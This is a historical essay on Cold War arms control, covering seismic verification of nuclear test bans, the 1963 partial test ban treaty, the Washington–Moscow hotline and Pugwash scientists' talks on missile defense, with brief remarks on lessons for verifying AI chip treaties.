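An explosion in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. A deep underground explosion can trap its debris in the rock, so distant observers have to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

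In 1958 the best way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so every seismograph should first record a push. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and some stations usually record a pull first. A clear initial pull indicates an earthquake. But if the signal is weak, the earth's constant background vibration can hide the first movement.

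Small explosions are hard to identify because their signals are weak and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The smaller the tests that monitors have to detect, the more ambiguous events there will be. Inspectors then have to visit the site and look for tunnels, shafts or equipment. The search might cover 40 to 80 square miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, and inspectors might still have to drill hundreds of feet to find radioactive material.

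Suppose a country hides ten tests among 100 unidentified events a year. Inspectors who visit ten of these events at random have about a two-in-three chance of reaching at least one test site. If there are 1,000 events, their chance falls to about one in ten, and they would need about 100 visits to restore the original odds. Real inspectors could improve their odds by using intelligence reports to choose sites, but they might reach the right place and still find nothing.

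### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a detection system before diplomats negotiated a ban. Experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. As Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American delegation included the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a ban, and Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter. Its chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral.

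Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected a purely technical discussion. But the scientists could not design a detection network without deciding how small a test it had to catch, and that depended on how much cheating a government could tolerate. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) found that Washington had given its delegates no guidance on this. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat.

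The experts considered three networks of control posts. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet side, proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 percent of underground explosions of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet Union would obviously reject so many. William Penney, a British physicist, then presented a compromise with about 170 posts on land and several ships.

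Penney's network would work best for explosions of five kilotons or more. It would correctly identify about 90 percent of the earthquakes that produced signals as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year could still not be told apart from explosions. Fisk tried desperately to find out whether Washington could accept the risk, but got no answer. The two sides recommended the network anyway, and the diplomats used it as their starting point.

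The Soviet experts made real concessions. They accepted the principle of on-site inspection, occasional sampling flights with foreign observers, and 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 staff each. Evidence sometimes changed their minds. When they overestimated how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion in the air, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 records of past tests, and the Soviet side accepted the shorter distances.

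Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, described this episode in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Many American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union wanted a ban so it could test secretly while the West stopped. Scoville reported that every Western delegate he discussed this with had changed his mind. Scoville thought the Soviet Union would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk being caught cheating. In September 1961 it openly ended a voluntary pause in testing, which fits his prediction, although it had not yet signed a treaty.

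### New data and more earthquakes

The experts had based their estimates for underground tests mainly on one nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958, just before the diplomats met, the United States set off two larger underground explosions that produced useful seismic data. Based on these data, American seismologists lowered their estimate of Rainier's seismic magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

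This change was well within the 0.4 margin of error, but small earthquakes are so common that it greatly increased the number that might be mistaken for explosions. The seismologists also decided that the first movement was reliable only if it was three times as strong as the background vibration, rather than twice.

A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner estimated how many earthquakes on land the Geneva network would fail to identify each year.

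| Estimate | Equivalent to 5 kilotons or more | Equivalent to 10 kilotons or more | Equivalent to 20 kilotons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | Not given | Not given |
| Same network, after the new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Network with better equipment and methods | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The United States gave the new data to the Soviet delegation on 5 January 1959, before the panel had finished and without proposing what to do about it. Eisenhower thought the government had to tell the truth, and the data would have leaked anyway. Officials also doubted that the departments in Washington could agree on a reasonable proposal. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the Americans of looking for an excuse to send in more inspectors. James Wadsworth, the American negotiator, later wrote that the announcement "spread a pall over the negotiations."

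The experts had helped start the negotiations by agreeing on figures they had little data to support, and when they corrected those figures, the correction looked like bad faith.

### Teller, Bethe and the cavity argument

Edward Teller wanted stronger evidence against a ban. After the Geneva conference he asked scientists at his weapons laboratory and at RAND to think of ways to hide a test. They considered exploding a bomb inside a porous container like an eggshell, or an expandable one like a lung. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, had the most convincing idea, which was to explode the bomb in a large underground cavity.

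An ordinary underground explosion melts and crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside. The pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back without breaking, so the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, might then produce the same signal as an ordinary one-kiloton explosion.

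Hans Bethe, who supported a ban and had chaired a PSAC working group on it, had told the Geneva conference that muffling an explosion in this way was impossible. When Latter presented his calculation in January 1959, Bethe accepted it almost at once. He later estimated that the reduction could be as large as a factor of 700.

The practical difficulty was digging the cavity in secret. To muffle a ten-kiloton explosion fully, a country would need a cavity about 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground, which meant removing some 24 million cubic feet of rock. But RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* reported that experiments in salt had confirmed the muffling effect, and that some existing cavities might be large enough to hide a 20-kiloton test. Evidence from nuclear explosions remained scarce, and the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) still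 described the data as very sparse and mostly decades old.

Bethe and Teller agreed that the method could work but disagreed about what should follow from it. Teller didn't trust the Soviet Union to keep a ban, and he thought that more testing would mainly help the West and that no inspection system could be good enough. Jacobson and Stein point out that these views had little to do with science. Bethe still thought an effective system was possible and wanted more research. PSAC had told Eisenhower in 1958 that a halt would help the United States keep its technical lead. The two camps therefore disagreed about who would gain from a ban, whether the Soviet Union would cheat, and how much it could learn from a few hidden tests.

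The government kept Latter's theory secret until December 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to evade detection. Officials who worried that tests could be hidden in underground cavities therefore had to argue in public about the difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes. Supporters of a ban did not know about the theory, so they could not respond to it.

### Scientists who disagreed by nationality

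Soviet and American experts met again in Geneva in November and December 1959 to discuss the new data. This time they could not agree. They fitted different formulas to the explosions, where *M* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The American and Soviet formulas give magnitudes that differ by only about 0.1 for a 20-kiloton explosion. For one kiloton, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. The American experts expected about 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet experts expected 3,000.

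The difference arose partly because the two sides trusted different measurements. Yuri Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, left out records from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions because he thought they were unreliable. The Americans kept them and accused him of distorting the statistics. The Soviet side also rejected the cavity theory, and one of its experts suggested that a large hole might even strengthen the signal.

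Barth found that every expert took his own country's side. He found no evidence that the Americans had orders to stress disagreement, or that the Soviet experts did not believe what they said. The American position was probably not just a cover for opposing a ban, since Bethe and Latter, who disagreed about the ban, both defended the cavity theory in Geneva. But the data were uncertain enough for competent scientists to reach the conclusion that suited their government.

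### Inspection quotas and seismic research

The negotiators could also limit inspections without agreeing on the number of earthquakes. Early in 1959 Fedorov privately told a British negotiator that the Soviet Union might find a fixed yearly number of inspections easier to accept than unlimited inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, put the idea to Khrushchev, who adopted it that April. Each side would choose which suspicious events to inspect in the other's territory, up to the yearly limit. Khrushchev argued that the mere possibility of an inspection would discourage cheating.

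In February 1960 the United States accepted an inspection quota in principle. It proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of at least 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet Union agreed to the magnitude limit, provided everyone also stopped smaller tests while scientists from both sides did more research. This near-agreement faltered after the U-2 incident.

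The Berkner panel had recommended spending more than $52 million on seismic research over two years. The Pentagon set up a program called Vela and, according to Barth, raised government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. By 1962 the results made detection look easier again. American officials now expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, about 40 percent of their earlier estimate. They had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year, and in August 1962 they said they would accept fewer than 12. They also agreed to let Soviet citizens run the stations in the Soviet Union, under international observation.

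Some objections remained even as instruments improved. Paul Nitze told a Senate subcommittee that even under the August proposal, a country could probably hide tests of two or three kilotons in loose soil and tests of well over ten kilotons in a cavity. He added that most of the important scientific principles could be studied in tests below three kilotons.

The research was still worthwhile. Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that today's test-ban monitoring system has about 300 stations and no known major failures. Baker argues that governments should similarly develop ways to verify the use of AI chips, and start with a limited inspection system, before they need a strong treaty. The events of 1959 support this advice, because negotiators were trying to settle inspection rules while seismologists were still learning what their instruments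 could detect.

### The sealed-station proposal

In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested putting automatic seismic stations in sealed boxes. The host country would install them and later hand over the records for outside experts to examine. The seals would show whether anyone had tampered with the instruments.

Sealed stations addressed a worry on each side. The Soviet Union feared that foreign staff at control posts would spy, while the Americans feared that local staff would falsify the records, which could be as easy as switching a few wires so that a push looked like a pull. Sealed stations needed no permanent foreign staff and were harder to alter.

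The Soviet government took up the proposal, and in December 1962 Khrushchev offered three such stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. His government had offered three inspections in 1960 but had since refused any compulsory ones. The Americans liked the stations but wanted more of them, and would not accept them as a substitute for inspections. They asked for eight to ten inspections and then came down to seven.

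Khrushchev thought he had already met the American demand. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean replied that he had mentioned eight to ten.

The difference between three and seven inspections mattered. If a country hid ten tests among 75 unidentified events, three random inspections would have about a 35 percent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven would have about a 65 percent chance. But no one could show that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. Kennedy also had to defend his number to a sceptical Senate, and Khrushchev had to defend his to officials who regarded any inspection as espionage. The proposal for sealed stations went no further at the time. Negotiators returned to it in the late 1970s, but those talks also ended without a treaty.

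### The Moscow treaty

A ban that exempted underground tests would avoid the dispute over inspections. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Brazil and other nonaligned countries pressed for a partial ban in 1962. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva, one covering all tests and the other only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The partial draft required no international inspectors. The Soviet Union rejected it on the grounds that it would legalize underground testing.

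On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban after all. The unsettled German question and public protest over fallout were among the political pressures for an agreement. The talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, led the American team. Lord Hailsham led the British team, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, led the Soviet team. Harriman brought Carl Kaysen, Adrian Fisher, John McNaughton and Frank Press, a seismologist who had argued with the Soviet experts in 1959.

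Harriman first raised a complete ban, but the Soviet side still refused inspections. The negotiators then worked from the previous August's draft of a partial ban. They argued mainly about its wording on peaceful nuclear explosions and withdrawal. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions and got a withdrawal clause. The three delegations initialed the treaty on 25 July, ten days after the talks opened, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

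The partial ban was easier to monitor, but some violations could still go undetected. In 1962 American officials had admitted that they could not reliably detect tests in deep space, or explosions of less than a kiloton in the air over the Soviet Union. The governments accepted these risks and did without the network of international control posts that the experts had designed in 1958.

Teller testified against the treaty in the Senate, arguing that it would hold back missile defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on conditions that included a vigorous program of underground tests. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

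### What happened to the number of tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced new fallout. France and China did not sign the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

The treaty did not reduce the number of tests for long. The United States carried out about 1,030 nuclear tests, around 700 of them after the treaty. The Soviet Union carried out 715, almost 500 of them after the treaty. Both countries could keep developing warheads through underground tests, including warheads for MIRVs. A second treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but Barth considers this a marginal restriction.

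## The Washington–Moscow hotline

On 20 June 1963, while the test ban talks were stuck on inspections, the superpowers agreed to set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. This smaller agreement needed no inspections, and *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes it as their first bilateral arms control agreement. It is also the clearest case of a crisis leading governments to adopt an idea that had already been proposed. American officials had been hearing the suggestion for about five years, but neither government treated it as urgent until the Cuban missile crisis.

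### Who thought of it

According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin first proposed the link to American officials in 1958. Gorkin edited *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. In 1960 he published an open letter calling for a hotline and raised the idea with both Khrushchev and Kennedy, who expressed interest. Gerard Smith, the head of policy planning at the State Department, and his colleague Henry Owen also took up the idea.

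Accounts differ on who first suggested the hotline. Peter George's 1958 novel *Red Alert* describes a nuclear war that grows out of poor communication, and IEEE-USA InSight reports that several people suggested a hotline after the novel appeared. Some accounts say the Soviet Union had publicly suggested one even earlier.

Schelling's claim is the best supported by contemporary evidence, at least for 1961. A memorandum of 21 June 1961, published by the State Department, traces the proposal to a panel on "war by miscalculation" that Schelling led. The panel took it to John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on arms control, who took it to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. Rusk approved it and suggested that Kennedy raise it with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit that month. Kennedy did not raise it, and George McGhee, who sent the memorandum, had heard that Kennedy was simply too busy with other matters.

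The memorandum does not show that Schelling had the idea in 1958. It does not mention Gorkin either, although it refers to past statements by Khrushchev in favour of a link, which may include his reply to Gorkin. There is a hint about Owen in the label of the policy planning file that held the surviving copy, "HO Chron," which was probably his. Much of the rest depends on memory. *The emergence of cooperation* based its account of the hotline on interviews and on William Ury's 1985 book *Beyond the Hotline*.

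### How a call might prevent a war

McGhee expected a crisis over Berlin that year and thought it could set off the mutual fear of surprise attack that Schelling had described. He hoped a direct line would reduce the danger.

A leader who fears an attack learns little by asking about it, since an attacker would deny it. The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link*, a draft from April 1961, suggested a better use for a direct line. If American radar gave an ambiguous warning, the president could tell Khrushchev what it had detected and say that American bombers were taking off as a precaution. If a Soviet attack was under way, Khrushchev would know that he had lost the advantage of surprise and might call it off. If there was no attack, he would probably see the bombers as a defensive measure and could put his own forces on alert. Either way, both sides would have an alternative to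 striking first.

The hotline could also help if a missile or bomber escaped control. The government responsible could warn the other side, which would probably believe it, because a government starting a nuclear war would be unlikely to send only one weapon and give warning of it.

The CIA analysts had several objections:

- There might not be enough time. Missiles flew quickly, and the analysts doubted that Khrushchev could always reach the Kremlin's communications when he was travelling.
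- In a crisis, governments often bluff by keeping their intentions unclear. A leader with a direct line might demand answers that the other did not want to give, which could make the crisis worse.
- Khrushchev might use the line to apply pressure, for example by calling whenever American bombers held a large exercise. He might also use the proposal to push for wider disarmament talks.
- West Germany and France might fear that the superpowers would settle matters without them. The analysts thought that consulting the allies first would prevent serious trouble.

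### Interest without urgency

The Berlin crisis revived the State Department's interest in July 1961, and Khrushchev privately confirmed that he still liked the idea. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962. In June the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that included a link but tied it to a wider disarmament program, much as the CIA analysts had feared. The talks then stalled.

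Kennedy did not seem to mind lacking a direct telephone line to Khrushchev. When a reporter asked on 23 July 1962 whether he was making progress on one, Kennedy said he had not done that, and that communication was not the problem at the time. "We understand each other, but we differ," he said, according to the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1962). But at the same news conference, part of which went live to Europe through the new Telstar satellite, he also said that faster communications would make people everywhere more secure.

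His answer was reasonable, because the two governments disagreed about who should control access to Berlin, and a telephone could not have changed that. But it could help leaders who wanted to avoid a war and were running out of time to tell each other so. Kennedy and Khrushchev were in that position three months later.

### What the missile crisis added

During the crisis, a letter from Khrushchev usually had to go through the American embassy in Moscow. It had to be translated, encoded, cabled to Washington and decoded there. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013) reports that this took more than 12 hours for one of his messages.

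Such delays were dangerous because the two sides' positions were changing within a day. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to remove the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to decide which letter to answer and guess why the terms had changed. IEEE-USA InSight reports that Khrushchev sent the harsher offer because he thought Kennedy had ignored the first. If so, the slow cables made a settlement harder, but Khrushchev may instead have decided that he could get more.

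Both leaders eventually used public broadcasts to save time. Moscow radio carried Khrushchev's second offer and, on 28 October, his decision to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy replied to that broadcast before the official text reached him. But a leader who makes an offer on the radio cannot easily change it, and his allies and critics hear it at the same moment as his opponent.

On 12 December, about six weeks after the crisis, the United States gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a paper proposing ways to reduce the risk of accidental war, including a direct link between Washington and Moscow. On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union announced that it would accept the link without waiting for wider disarmament. The two governments signed an agreement to establish it 11 weeks later. The White House (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward."

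### A teleprinter, not a telephone

The *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* provided for a teleprinter terminal in each capital, not the red telephone of popular imagination. A cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected the terminals and could carry messages in both directions at once. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup, according to the copy of the agreement held by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

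The two sides also exchanged teleprinters so that each could print the other's alphabet. The United States sent four to Moscow, according to *Moscow-Washington Hot Line Up and Running*. Operators tested the line in August, and it opened on the 30th.

Schelling's panel had proposed a telephone. The governments chose text because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide hastily, and an interpreter might mistranslate him. Written messages gave both leaders time to consult their advisers and choose their words, and were still much faster than the cables of October 1962.

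Schelling thought the superpowers would also need to communicate during a war, to keep it limited and to stop it. But Miller cites a 1991 study by the strategist Desmond Ball, who found that the hotline could not survive a major nuclear exchange. It would therefore probably fail when the leaders most needed to end such an exchange.

### The 1967 war

The superpowers first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The United States supported Israel, and the Soviet Union supported the Arab states. Between 5 and 10 June, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages. The line also carried a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister.

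The hotline was most useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin why, so that Moscow would not think the United States was entering the war. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had. Johnson's message was close to what the CIA analysts had recommended in 1961. He explained a movement that Soviet forces could see for themselves, which was more convincing than a general promise of peace.

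The hotline also helped to correct a false report. Soviet newspapers had repeated Egypt's claim that American planes were taking part in the fighting, and American complaints through ordinary channels had achieved little. When Johnson complained on the hotline, Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, whose crews had seen no American planes in the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the crews had reported, so American diplomats kept trying to disprove the accusation.

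Other exchanges went less well because the governments worked more slowly than the machines. On the night of 5 June, Soviet leaders apparently decided what Kosygin should say next, but they did not send the message until about ten hours later. Johnson's answer reached Moscow after the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations had begun their next meeting.

On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin threatened to take all necessary actions, "including military," if Israel did not stop. Johnson's replies contained no threat. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a cease-fire and did not intend to take Damascus. But he ordered American warships closer to the Syrian coast, according to McNamara. The leaders exchanged six messages in a little over three hours, and the fighting soon ended. Moscow had also sent a KGB officer to ask an American official how Washington would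 respond to Soviet intervention, but they met for lunch too late for the official's answer to affect the leaders' exchange.

After the war, Johnson told Kosygin that the hotline had eased the situation. Simon and Simon only partly agree. They point out that the Soviet Union did not use the line in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped most, and that Kosygin's threat increased the danger. By 10 June, Israel had also captured the territory it wanted in Syria and was ready to stop, so the messages may deserve only some of the credit.

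Later American leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he had done so during the India–Pakistan war of 1971, and President Carter said he used it to send his toughest message as president, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still thought the line worth keeping, and they added satellite circuits in the 1970s, fax machines in the 1980s and email in 2008.

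### Whether having the idea ready made the difference

The hotline was unusually easy to accept because it cost little and took away no weapons. It needed no inspectors, since each side could check that the line worked by sending a test message. No military service or laboratory had much reason to oppose it.

More ambitious proposals did less well after the same crisis. Experts had put far more work into a complete test ban than into the hotline, but the ban failed because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The American paper of December 1962 also proposed measures such as advance notice of large military movements, but the hotline was the only one of its proposals that the two sides agreed on in 1963.

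Good preparation and a frightening event may therefore not be enough to get a government to adopt an idea when some people would lose something by it. Supporters also have to overcome those people's opposition, which a crisis may strengthen. For example, a general who has just come close to war may want more weapons.

The crisis would probably have produced a hotline even if nobody had proposed one. Both leaders had suffered from the delays, and the remedy used ordinary telegraph equipment. A magazine editor was promoting the idea at about the same time as Schelling, so it did not take an expert to think of it. The experts mainly contributed by explaining how a link could prevent an accidental war and by getting the proposal to the secretary of state.

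Without their early work, the two governments might have taken a few months longer to set up a link, or chosen a telephone. American officials already knew the main objections, and Soviet officials had already put a link in a draft treaty, so neither side had to wonder whether the proposal was a trick. But the longest delay after the crisis was the nearly four months Moscow took to accept the American proposal, and more preparation in Washington might not have shortened it.

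The hotline would have been more useful if the United States and the Soviet Union had adopted it sooner. Rusk suggested that Kennedy raise the idea in Vienna 16 months before the missile crisis, and in 1963 the line was working ten weeks after the two sides signed the agreement, so they could easily have had one by October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev went through the crisis without it, and they could return to the proposal afterwards only because they had avoided a war.

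## Pugwash and the Soviet experts

The superpowers could agree on a hotline without sharing a theory of nuclear war. Limiting missile defenses was harder, because Soviet leaders needed a reason to leave their cities exposed. In 1964, American arms controllers began explaining their reasons for limiting defenses to Soviet scientists, first at the Pugwash conferences and then in a smaller group that grew out of them. Persuading the scientists took years, partly because few Soviet civilians knew much about their country's weapons.

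### From a manifesto to a conference

In 1944, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr suggested to President Roosevelt that scientists who knew each other could make the first unofficial contact with other countries about controlling the weapon. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill was so alarmed that he talked of locking Bohr up, according to von Hippel's *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024).

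The hydrogen bomb revived the idea. In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement that became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Its eleven signers, most of them Nobel Prize winners, warned that the new weapon endangered the human race and called on scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Kraft and Sachse (2020) point out in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that only one signer, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Communist bloc.

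The scientists met two years later in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting, had a house. Four of the 22 scientists were Soviet. Their leader was Alexander Topchiev, a chemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the state body that ran much of the country's research. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project and later became Pugwash's secretary general, told Spencer (1994), in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, that the first discussions had been eye-opening.

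A small committee of American, British and Soviet scientists then turned the meeting into a regular event. They decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation. By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference. Delegates circulated papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days. Nobody was supposed to reveal who had said what. The organisers set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged picnics, concerts and walks, where delegates could talk more freely.

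Pugwash discussed nuclear testing from the start, and a 1962 meeting produced the sealed-station proposal for monitoring a test ban. Pugwash (1963) described a working group that discussed stationing officers from each side with the other side's troops. The group also considered destroying all nuclear missiles and bombers except a small "umbrella" force, which could deter an attack but not fight a major war. Pugwash (1964) claimed that such discussions had inspired a similar proposal that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made at the United Nations in 1962. This is plausible, but Pugwash may have overestimated its own influence.

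### How Moscow chose its delegates

The Soviet government chose delegates it considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them when they got home. Rotblat liked to say that the scientists represented nobody but themselves, but this was not really true of the Soviet delegates.

The Soviet side also sent minders, and Rotblat told Spencer that the organisers knew which members of the delegation worked for the KGB. One was Topchiev's interpreter at the 1957 meeting, who sometimes changed what Topchiev had said. Eugene Rabinowitch, the founder of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had grown up in St Petersburg and could tell the others when the translation was wrong. At a later conference, another minder publicly rebuked Vasily Emelyanov, a former head of the Soviet atomic energy agency, who could not answer back.

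Some of the most eminent Soviet physicists, including Igor Tamm and Lev Artsimovich, spoke their minds anyway. Rotblat knew of no one who was directly punished for it, but some delegates stopped coming, and he assumed this was because they had spoken out.

The Soviet delegates had better access to their leaders than Western delegates had to theirs. Officials in London and Washington distrusted Rotblat and Rabinowitch, who were political outsiders, while Topchiev had direct links to the Kremlin. Evangelista (2023) notes in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* that Soviet scientists had privileged access because their leaders respected scientists, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention.

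Western governments became more interested after the 1960 Moscow conference, which Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended shortly before they joined Kennedy's administration. From then on, Western delegations more often included government advisers, so ideas raised at a conference had a better chance of reaching officials on both sides.

### What Soviet civilians did not know

The two countries' experts were still very unequal.

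| | American civilians | Soviet civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about their own side's weapons | Many had security clearances through RAND, PSAC or JASON | Weapons scientists knew about their own projects, but most other civilians knew little |
| Published work | Books, journals and congressional hearings | Many Western publications, but hardly anything open about Soviet forces |
| Ways to influence policy | Consulting, government jobs and public criticism | Private advice through the Academy or the Communist Party |

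The Academy had an Institute of World Economy and International Relations, whose director, Anushavan Arzumanian, took an active part in Pugwash, according to Pugwash (1965). But he was an economist, and the armed forces controlled Soviet nuclear strategy. The Academy did not set up an institute to study the United States until 1967, when RAND was more than 20 years old and SALT was two years away.

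Georgi Arbatov, who had worked for the Party's Central Committee, directed the new institute. His staff could read American books and testimony and explain American policy to Soviet leaders, but they knew far less about Soviet missiles. Arbatov told Spencer that he had sometimes relied on information from his own side to deny what Americans said at conferences, and had later found that the Americans' figures were generally right.

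Secrecy continued at SALT itself. American negotiators recalled that General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer there, took one of them aside and said there was no need to discuss Soviet weapons in such detail in front of the Soviet civilians, some of whom were diplomats who were supposed to negotiate limits on those weapons. Alexander Shchukin, a scientist on the delegation, did know a good deal about them, though. The two sides worked largely from American figures for Soviet forces, and the Soviet Union did not supply official numbers until the next round of talks, in the late 1970s.

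Soviet civilians' limited access to military data helps explain why ideas spread slowly. An American who doubted an Air Force claim could ask RAND or PSAC to check it, but a Soviet civilian who challenged a general often had only American figures to cite, which the general could dismiss as enemy propaganda. A Soviet delegate who found an American argument convincing might be unable to test it against Soviet data or argue for it at home. Unofficial talks work best when participants on both sides know the facts and can reach decision-makers. It is worth checking whether dialogues with Chinese AI scientists meet these conditions.

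### Why "kontrol" misled

The term "arms control" also caused trouble in translation. In English, to control something is to direct or restrain it, but the Russian word *kontrol* usually means checking or inspection. A Soviet official who heard a literal translation might think the Americans wanted to inspect Soviet weapons and leave them all in place. Soviet diplomats already complained that the West wanted control without disarmament.

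The Soviets had reason to worry about inspection. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and relied partly on secrecy to protect them. An inspector who counted the missiles would also learn where they were. Some Americans thought mobile missiles could solve this problem, because information about their positions would soon be out of date.

The disagreement was therefore only partly about language, but the translation did obscure how much of Schelling's theory required no inspectors. The later talks were about "limitation," in Russian *ogranichenie*, a word that did not suggest inspection.

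### The 1964 paper on missile defense

*Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow in 1962. Early in 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, Jack Ruina, who had run ARPA, and Murray Gell-Mann, a member of JASON, presented a paper against putting such defenses around cities. Gell-Mann later recalled that Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House, presented the paper with them.

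Gell-Mann had already written a report on missile defense for the American government, but it was too highly classified for many officials to read. At Udaipur he could make the case openly. He argued that a missile defense could not really protect a city, because an attacker had so many ways to defeat or get around it, but that it would still speed up the arms race and make striking first more tempting.

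The argument was also about cost. If stopping a one-rouble missile costs three roubles, the attacker can always afford to add more missiles than the defender can stop. Decoys make it even cheaper to overwhelm the defense.

By one account, a Soviet delegate who heard the argument assumed the interpreter had made a mistake, because he could not believe that anyone would object to a country defending itself.

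The authors had shown the paper to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy, and met them for breakfast the next morning. Gell-Mann, in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, recalled that nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Most of the Soviet scientists seemed afraid to talk. Their leader, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was a physicist and a vice-president of the Academy. He was in good standing with the Party and could say more.

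Millionshchikov began by quoting Bohr's remark that a theory had to be crazy to be correct, and said the paper did very well by that standard because it was "completely crazy." People in Moscow recognised him in the street and asked what Soviet science could do to protect them from American missiles. When he said that a government that refused to defend them "would not receive a single vote at the next election," the Americans tried not to laugh too loudly, since Soviet voters had only one candidate to choose from.

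His objection was more reasonable than the joke about elections suggests. Later that year Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet general, argued in a Moscow journal that a country with good defenses could depend on its own efforts instead of its enemy's goodwill. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War, so few of its citizens would have thought it strange to want this. The Americans were asking the Soviets to trust a theory about how frightened governments behave, which many American generals also rejected.

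### How Millionshchikov changed his mind

That summer Gell-Mann went to a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. He was working alone at the back of the cafeteria when he noticed Millionshchikov going from table to table, looking for someone. Millionshchikov sat down, asked Gell-Mann whether he remembered the paper, told him, "it's not so crazy," and left. Gell-Mann concludes in *Millionshchikov's message to me* that delivering that message was apparently the only reason for Millionshchikov's trip.

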